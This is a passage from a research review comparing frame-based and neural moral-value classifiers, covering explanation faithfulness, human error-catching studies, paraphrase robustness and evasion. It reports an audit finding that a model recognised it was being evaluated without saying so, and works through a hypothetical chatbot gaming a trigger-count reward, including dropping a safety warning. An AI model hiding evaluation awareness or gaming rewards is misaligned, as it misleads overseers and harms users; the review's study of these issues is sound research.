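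Researchers can test whether a feature matters by changing it. If they suppress the activity that seems to represent harm and the harm label disappears, while labels for other values stay the same, they have much better evidence than a description can provide. Dasdan and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues that comes close to this test. Yu and colleagues found patterns of activity related to moral foundations in several families of models, and altering those patterns changed the models' outputs. The patterns can therefore influence an answer, but to show that they produced the label on a particular tweet, an auditor would have to intervene while the model was processing that tweet.

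A newer method translates a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe a piece of internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the higher the reward for both. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model recognised that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output.

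The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, with phrases that help the second copy but mislead a human reader, which would resemble the leakage in concept bottleneck models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training. An auditor could use these descriptions to investigate whether a classifier that labels a tweet as harm is representing an injury or only the topic, though there seems to be no published test of this on value labels.

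A complete account of a network's workings still looks distant. Anthropic's interpretability team used to have full understanding as its main long-term goal, but Lindsey writes that it now prioritises research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining every mechanism has proved difficult, while translating a network's activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025.

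The two teams study models far larger than the BERT classifiers trained to detect values. A small classifier with ten labels may be easier to analyse, and anyone with its weights can run as many interventions as they like. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has only its text output, which rules out most of these methods.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models because an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't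 tell which cases those are.

Her second argument is that people usually gain little by using a black box. When the data are meaningful measurements, such as age and number of previous arrests, she finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. In one example, a few short rules predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

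The first argument applies best to explanations that imitate a model, such as a simple formula fitted to its outputs. It applies less to minimal pairs and interventions, which test the model itself, but these methods cover only what an auditor thinks to test.

The second argument does not carry over easily to moral text, because a system must first extract meaningful features from a tweet. The frame-based detector has so far scored lower than BERT, though in separate tests. It also isn't fully interpretable in Rudin's sense, because FRED is partly statistical.

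Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, questions how much interpretability should matter. He points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanisms they did not understand, because trials showed that the drugs worked. On this view, careful testing can justify using a model that nobody can explain. The comparison is weaker for value labels, because a trial can measure how many patients recover, while the answer key for a moral corpus summarizes conflicting opinions. Even if the answer key is doubtful, a reviewer who sees the grounds for a label can judge whether they are good.

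Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They suggest measuring how faithful an explanation is and for which inputs, then deciding whether that is enough for the purpose, since no explanation of a complex model is likely to be perfect. Someone choosing tweets for a human to read can tolerate more error than someone deciding whose account to suspend. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that developers who call a model inherently interpretable should have to prove it by the same tests as everyone else. A frame-based detector would probably pass those tests at the lookup stage. Rudin's proposed rule would apply to value detection if such a detector could also match BERT's accuracy on the same tweets.

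## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the steps?

Experiments only partly support an assumption behind Rudin's case for interpretable models, that people can make good use of what they see. Seeing how a model works helps people predict what it will do, but in the largest set of experiments it made them slightly worse at correcting a large mistake. Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than value detection, such as pricing apartments and checking answers to science problems.

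### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk site. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, but the two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment in the test. The shorter formula was:

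price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula works fairly well for ordinary apartments but overvalues extra bathrooms. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which they considered far too high.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more, with the unusual ones last. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group priced the apartments without a model.

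People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they evidently understood it. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact version as a black box. But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. The gap, estimated from the test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second.

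The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for about $649,000, but the two-fact formula priced it at $1.19 million. Seeing a formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price, but those who saw one made less accurate final estimates. People with no model did better than those who had one.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. This time, seeing the formula made no difference on the odd apartments. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, went back to showing the model from the start, but half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but with the warning there was no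 significant difference between the two groups.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much information, which distracted them from the apartment. They also suspected anchoring, since people who understood the formula had written down a high guess of the price the model would predict and might have stayed near it. But the gap remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that guess, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

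The warning fits the overload explanation, but it would probably help anyone who had missed the extra bathrooms, whatever the reason. If too much information were the main problem, people should also have been clearly worse at correcting the mistake with the eight-fact formula than with the two-fact one, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of facts.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to moral labels. Annotators often disagree about a tweet's label, so it is less settled than an apartment's selling price. A trace also picks out particular words in each text, whereas the formula was the same for every apartment. The formula's mistake came from leaving out the number of bedrooms, so the nearest equivalent in a trace is a missing trigger, not a visible error such as the wrong sense of "course".

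The participants' task also differed from an auditor's, since they were pricing one apartment at a time, not looking for faults in the model. The researchers were looking for faults, and they found this one by reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. The formula helped them examine the model, even though it hindered the participants who were using it.

### Checking a language model's reasoning

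*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in reasoning about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture and a description of a situation, a language model's verdict on whether it was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

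Participants reported an error in 69% of the contradictory cases and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the intact cases, so some reports in the missing-step cases may have been guesses. Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in the ordinary output of six models. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of these steps may have seemed too obvious to state, but the result is still a bad sign for frame-based traces, which usually don't record missing triggers.

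People who agreed with the verdict tended to report fewer errors. People also reported an error more often when the reasoning was hedged (50% of the time) than when it sounded confident (41%). A list of triggers contains no hedging, but nobody seems to have tested whether readers see such a list as confident.

Everyone in that study saw the reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with five groups of 25 people. The participants had finished high school, and each judged eight answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

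| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It helped them confirm correct answers but not catch mistakes, which auditors need to do. The paper concludes that reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but these figures do not support that for the full reasoning. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so that advantage could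 easily be chance.

The participants were also poor judges of what they could learn from an explanation. In 83% of cases, they said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the model had reached it, although a different model had written that argument afterwards. They said the same of the model's own reasoning in only 56.5% of cases.

The layout of the reasoning may matter as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, then showed the solutions to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people located 95.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that began with a plan, they located 57.1% and raised false alarms on 19.2%, yet this format was the most common favourite,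 chosen by 26% of people. Each person judged only one solution per format, so a few different answers could change the ranking. Even so, asking auditors which format they prefer is evidently a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they find with it.

### Explanations with roles

Frame-based traces can show who did what to whom, and *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar display in content moderation. In the study, 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts had coloured tags on the relevant words, marking, for example, the target of the abuse and a dehumanising comparison. Another third came with only the general rule that the post supposedly broke, and the rest had no explanation.

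The tags made moderators 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post, while the general rule did not change their speed. Neither changed accuracy significantly, even on the 10% of posts where the researchers had deliberately supplied a wrong explanation. So the tags did not help moderators catch more mistakes, and the wrong tags did not noticeably mislead them. These moderators were experienced and knew the policy well. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

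In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025), GPT-4o labelled 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with a moral foundation and with who or what did good or harm, or received it. Nine volunteers, mostly researchers, then approved or corrected the labels. A majority approved 90.8% of the labels when they could see GPT-4o's explanations, but only 64.8% when they could not.

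Islam and Goldwasser measure accuracy by whether the volunteers approved GPT-4o's labels, but they had no independent answer key. The explanations may have helped the volunteers recognise good labels, or persuaded them to accept bad ones. The volunteers' agreement with each other was 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement, whereas people who label moral tweets without suggestions often disagree. The high agreement may be partly because approving a suggestion is easier than choosing a label, but GPT-4o's answers could also have influenced everyone in the same direction.

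No published study seems to have tested whether people can find faults in a frame-based or ontology-based moral classifier. The public demonstration of sandra, which Lazzari and colleagues built, would be a good place to test this. A visitor types in a sentence and sees its roles, with a bar for each value showing how far the sentence fits the value's description. Lazzari and colleagues say the display lets users understand and trust the results and reduces their mental effort, but they report no test with users. Such a test would be worthwhile because users could easily think a long bar beside "harm" means the system has labelled the sentence as harm, when the bar shows only how far the sentence fits the description.

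Two related projects come close to testing this. *Exploring Values in Museum Artifacts in the SPICE project* (Kadastik, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) describes an ontology-based program that assigns moral values to museum objects and shows the keywords responsible. It labelled a catapult as degradation because the object's Wikipedia page contained "weapons" and "molestation". The keywords make the label easy to question, but the preliminary evaluation used only 12 objects, too few to measure how often people would catch such errors. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) analysed answers from 245 people who read a robot's explanations of its moral judgments. The study tested whether they understood the robot's principles, not whether they could find faults in them.

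A trace may add little when people check one label at a time. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares two tasks in which people received explanations from a model. The explanations reliably helped people detect deception. They barely helped people judge whether a review was positive, because they contained little that people could not work out for themselves. Value labels are probably closer to the second task, since most readers can see that a murder involves harm. But readers cannot tell from the text which database entry produced the label, so a trace should be more useful for finding and fixing faults.

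### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in a frame-based detector and a neural classifier, then giving auditors equal time to find and repair them. The design could follow *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which tested explanation methods against four kinds of planted fault and studied whether 54 people could identify defective models.

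The table lists three possible faults, each with a version for both systems. An engineer would adjust each fault until it affected about the same share of tweets in both systems, since a more common fault is easier to find.

| Fault | In the frame-based detector | In the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals count as purity | Link the entry for hospitals to purity | Label training tweets about hospitals as purity |
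| Theft does not count as cheating | Delete the triggers for theft | Remove the cheating label from training tweets about theft |
| Charging a phone counts as a criminal charge | Make the parser choose the legal sense of "charge" | Give training tweets about phone charging the labels of tweets about criminal charges |

For each system, half of the auditors would see its explanations (traces for the detector, word scores for the classifier), and the other half would see only texts and labels. All auditors could type in new sentences to test the system. Without the label-only groups, it would be unclear whether a good result for the detector came from its traces or from its simple rules.

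The researchers should not tell auditors what kinds of fault to expect, because *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) warns that explanations may not reveal faults that users do not already suspect. Recording how long auditors take to find each fault would also fill a gap, since *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) reports that earlier evaluations have mostly ignored speed.

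Each auditor might have two hours and six planted faults to find, two of each kind. The researchers would count three things:

- **Faults found.** The auditor must say what triggers the wrong label, not just point to a tweet that has one. Missing triggers need a separate count, because a trace could help with false links and do nothing for omissions.
- **False alarms.** Both systems already make many mistakes of their own, so auditors will report real faults that nobody planted. A panel that does not know which system produced a label should review these reports before anyone counts them as false alarms.
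- **Successful repairs.** The auditor edits the trigger list, the parser's rules or the training data, and the researchers rerun the system on new tweets. A repair succeeds if the fault disappears and very few other labels get worse. Time spent retraining the classifier should be reported separately from the auditor's own working time.

The experiment would need more people than most of the studies above. Suppose that auditors with traces find 60% of the faults and those without find 45%, and that individual results vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A common rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives the number of people needed in each group:

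16 × 0.25² / 0.15² ≈ 44

Four groups would therefore need about 180 auditors. Testing whether traces help more than word scores do would need several times as many auditors, because that comparison combines the uncertainty of all four groups.

If auditors with traces found more faults than auditors who saw only the detector's labels, the difference would be due to the traces. If the two groups found equally many faults but both repaired more than the classifier's auditors did, the detector's advantage would be that it has a list people can edit.

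## Are explicit frames harder to exploit than a neural classifier?

On present evidence, explicit frames are probably no harder to exploit than a neural classifier, although people can find and close holes in an explicit trigger list more easily. No known study has compared how a frame-based detector and a neural classifier perform on reworded moral texts or against someone trying to cheat them. Asprino and colleagues compared the two only on the original tweets. Any answer therefore has to draw on robustness tests of neural classifiers, tests of parsers, and what follows from the design of a frame-based pipeline.

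A label can stop matching the property it stands for when a writer wants a particular label, when training rewards a language model for getting one, or when someone rewords a text with no intent to cheat. People naturally describe the same event in many ways, and a robust detector should treat all the versions alike. Results for ordinary rewording probably understate what a determined writer could do, because that writer can try many versions and keep the one that works.

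### Neural classifiers and ordinary rewording

Older moderation services were not robust to paraphrase. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested two services from Google, one from OpenAI and one from Clarifai on online comments. Translating the comments into German and back changed the share that a service flagged by 1.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Rewriting them with GPT-3.5 Turbo changed the share by 5.4 to 31.8 points. These are net changes, in which a comment that became "safe" cancels one that became "unsafe", so the share of labels that changed may be larger.

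The researchers read rewritten versions of 100 harmful Reddit comments and judged that 16 had become harmless. But OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before the rewrite, a much larger drop than the milder wording seems to justify.

The kind of rewording matters a great deal for moral verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four language models judge 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask who was in the wrong, along with several altered versions of each post. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Other edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Two reviewers read 100 altered posts, including some with added persuasive remarks, and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

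| Model | Verdict changed after surface edit | Verdict changed after retelling | Three runs on the original disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of surface edits as largely noise, since the models' verdicts also vary between repeated runs. This may understate the edits' effect. The last column counts a post if any of three runs differed, while the other columns compare one run with the majority verdict, so chance alone should change fewer verdicts than the last column suggests. Retelling has a clear effect either way. Across all the edits, models changed 54% of their "no one at fault" verdicts but only 9% of their verdicts that the other person was at fault, so a writer with a borderline case has the most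 to gain from choosing the wording carefully.

Newer models seem more consistent across paraphrases, though the tests were easier. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrases. With only ten pairs, the true rate could differ from the measured one by about 20 percentage points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 paraphrased prompts about choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It found no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living subject first. This is a net figure, so opposite shifts could cancel out, and two judges had already rejected any paraphrase that strayed from the original. Neither result shows that current models would give the same verdicts if the narrator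 changed.

When labels change, they seem more likely to miss a violation than to add a false one. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) gave nine models 27 variants of each test sentence, and most of the models changed "unfair" to "fair" more often than the reverse. Three of the four moderation services also erred mainly towards "safe" after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the texts. An auditor who checked only flagged texts would miss most such errors.

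A prompted classifier can also change its answer when the text stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions from the user's message to the system message, which developers use for standing instructions, and 22.5% of verdicts changed. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% changed. Asprino and colleagues' frame-based detector has no prompt, so it avoids this problem, but a hybrid that uses a language model as its parser has the same problem. When Devasier and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label roles, its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 depending on the output format. With instructions that GPT-4o had written, it fell to 0.23.

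Maintenance can break a classifier too. Many classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that another model computes from the text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examined toxicity classifiers whose embeddings had drifted slightly. Their ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85–90% to about 50%, no better than guessing, and they made 72% of their errors with high confidence. Changing the database behind a trigger list could also break the list, but an engineer could find the broken links by comparing the old and new entries.

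### Parsers and ordinary rewording

Frames have an advantage when different words describe the same situation. "Get even" and "retaliation" evoke the same frame, so swapping one for the other doesn't change a text's label. Changing "I" to "she" should also make little difference, because the detector looks up events and concepts and ignores who fills which role. By this reasoning, the retellings that changed about a quarter of the language models' verdicts would leave most of the detector's labels unchanged.

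Part of that stability comes from ignoring information. A program that labelled every text as harm would never change its label. The language models also had a harder task, since they were allocating blame. A fair comparison would have both systems detect values and would report accuracy alongside the number of changed labels.

The advantage also depends on whether the parser assigns equivalent entries to equivalent sentences. In 2021, *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* tested three leading parsers of another kind, which translate sentences into formal expressions. All three were more vulnerable to changes to the whole sentence than to changes to single words, and a more accurate parser was not necessarily more robust.

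Choosing a word's sense is a particular weak point, because the trigger may depend on it. Ballout and colleagues (2024), in *FOOL ME IF YOU CAN!*, built a test in which the context suggests the wrong meaning. In some sentences a single adjective misleads, as "muddy" would for a bank that takes deposits. In others the whole sentence does. BERT-large did better than the much larger GPT-4o on the misleading adjectives. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) reports these F1 scores on a choice between two answers:

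| Model | Ordinary sentence | Misleading adjective | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| T5-XL | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, trained to reason about nearby words | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first three models were almost perfect on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy fell much of the way to chance on the hardest ones. Qwen's accuracy fell far less, although it is a small model and was not trained on this dataset. Builders could therefore make a pipeline harder to exploit by replacing the component that chooses word senses.

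Current models are also much better at ordinary sense disambiguation than the systems available when Asprino and colleagues built their detector. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report that the best model chose the right WordNet sense from a supplied list 95.6% of the time. For years, specialised systems had scored between about 79% and 83% on an older version of the task. The researchers also released a small model that costs about $0.13 per million items, so a better component doesn't have to be expensive. But on the hardest items, agreement among three expert reviewers was only 0.54, where 1 is complete agreement. When experts can't agree on the sense, a writer can get a convenient reading without the parser making a clear mistake.

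Frame and role parsers have had less testing of this kind, and most of the evidence concerns unfamiliar text. Hartmann and colleagues found that SEMAFOR, the older parser that chose the right frame for about 60% of targets in tweets and web answers, was right for only 40% in a collection of sentences for roughly 100 selected words. Half of the word-frame pairs in that collection were missing from its training data. Its 82% accuracy on familiar text was partly due to easier words, since 54% of the targets there had only one possible frame, compared with 24% in the harder collection.

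A parser can also identify a situation that the text doesn't describe. Devasier and colleagues first trained Phi-4 only on sentences paired with their correct frames. When it had to choose between the possible frames of an ambiguous word, it was right 26% of the time, probably because it had learned to treat any frame in the prompt as correct. Including wrong candidates in the training raised accuracy to 86%. A value detector with the original fault could produce false triggers that all look orderly in the trace.

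Role labelling also depends on the tools that first analyse the grammar. Kabbach found that changing these tools could improve role labelling about as much as recent advances in the role labellers themselves. The present detector doesn't use roles to assign its labels, but the choice of grammar tools could affect a rule that did. None of these tests used FRED, so they show where its weaknesses probably lie but not how large they are.

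### A writer who wants a different label

Under the union rule, the frame-based detector needs only one trigger to assign a flattering label, so a company's praise of itself can get the same label as a customer's praise of the company.

A language model can at least take into account who is speaking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to posts, expecting it to help the narrator, but it increased verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models moved from blaming no one to blaming him. Other remarks still swayed the models. Adding that most people blamed the narrator raised verdicts against them by 4.3 points, though it is unclear how much of that was a reasonable response to new evidence.

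A writer can avoid a label if the detector's databases have gaps or if the parser picks a word sense with no link to the value. A current language model is probably harder to evade with unfamiliar words. Its errors are also harder to predict, so a writer may have to find them by trial and error.

Publishing the rules helps both auditors and people trying to avoid a label. Asprino and colleagues released ValueNet and a file showing the triggers behind each tweet's labels, which an outside auditor needs. Someone trying to avoid a label could study the same material without sending the system repeated queries that might alert its operator. Keeping the trigger list secret would slow that person down, but it would also deprive the public of the explanation that justified using frames. An operator could compromise by showing the full list only to approved auditors. Publishing a neural classifier's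 weights creates a similar dilemma because it lets both auditors and evaders run unlimited tests.

### What an exhaustive check can guarantee

The best argument for explicit frames is that someone can check the whole trigger list. De Giorgis's list for harm has 2,794 entries across four databases. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer could read them in about 23 hours. Nobody can check every possible input to a neural classifier, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words.

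Because the lookup is simple, we can be certain that the detector returns harm if and only if at least one entry in the graph has a link to harm. This is true of every possible graph, including graphs of sentences that nobody has written yet.

The effects of an edit are equally predictable, provided the parser stays the same. Adding a link from an entry to harm can add the harm label to some texts and remove "non-moral", but it cannot remove any other value. Deleting a link to harm can only remove the harm label, and a text left with no other value becomes "non-moral". An engineer can therefore add a link to catch texts that evaded detection without letting others evade it, though the new link may cause false alarms. Retraining a neural classifier does not guarantee this.

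Finding missing links takes longer than checking existing ones. WordNet 3.0 has about 117,000 synonym groups, and reading them all at the same speed would take nearly 1,000 hours for a single value. A language model could narrow the list first. But no review of the databases can find a word they don't contain, and people can invent words faster than a team can add them.

The guarantee also does not cover the parser. A reviewer can prove that the Killing frame leads to harm, but not that every description of a killing will evoke that frame. The parser has to handle the same unlimited range of sentences as an end-to-end classifier, so part of the problem has only moved to an earlier step.

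A rough calculation shows why good average accuracy offers limited protection here. Suppose that a parser misreads the decisive word 4.4% of the time, the error rate of the best model in Philippov and colleagues' test. If a writer tries ten wordings and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is:

1 − 0.956¹⁰ ≈ 0.36

The real figure could be lower, because a parser that parses one version correctly will often parse the others correctly, and because a wrong sense may still be linked to the same value. It could be much higher if the writer learns from each attempt. The same calculation applies to an end-to-end classifier. An operator can reduce the danger in either system by limiting repeated queries and having people read a random sample of unflagged texts.

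### A model trained to score well

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen to a value label if developers use it as a training reward. Unlike with reasoning shortcuts, the detector stays fixed, and training changes the model that writes the text.

Suppose a developer uses Asprino and colleagues' idea of scoring a value by its number of triggers to train a chatbot to write caring replies. Each reply has ten sentences. A sentence of practical advice contains one care trigger and is worth 1 point to the reader. A comforting sentence contains three care triggers. The first comforting sentence in a reply is worth 3 points, the second is worth 2, and any more are worth nothing.

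| Comforting sentences | Sentences of advice | Care triggers | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

If the chatbot's replies have at most two comforting sentences before training, the trigger count ranks them perfectly by usefulness, and a developer who tested the measure on those replies would find no fault in it. But training for a higher count pushes the chatbot past two comforting sentences, where a higher count no longer means a more useful reply, and the reply with the most triggers is the least useful.

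The existing union rule would not reward this repetition, because extra triggers don't change the label. But it would give every reply in the table the same reward, so the chatbot could earn the full reward with a single caring word and learn nothing about giving good advice. Penalising the harm label could do more damage. A warning that a faulty heater can kill people contains a harm trigger, so the chatbot could avoid the penalty by leaving the warning out.

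A neural classifier might handle the warning better, but it is also subject to Goodhart's law. It has learned associations that nobody listed, and training could exploit any of them. With a trigger list, a developer can at least predict some of the shortcuts to the reward and watch for them. If the average number of care triggers doubled while readers' ratings stayed flat, the developer could see in the trace which triggers were responsible. The developer would need to keep those ratings out of the training reward, or the model would be optimized for them too.

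*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) offers some related evidence, although its reward was not a value classifier. The study trained a language model using the model's own scores for its moral arguments. Training made the model's verdicts more consistent, but not much more independent of who was telling the story. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. When given each side's account of a conflict separately, the model still sided with the narrator in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced these rates to 2.1% and 26.8%.
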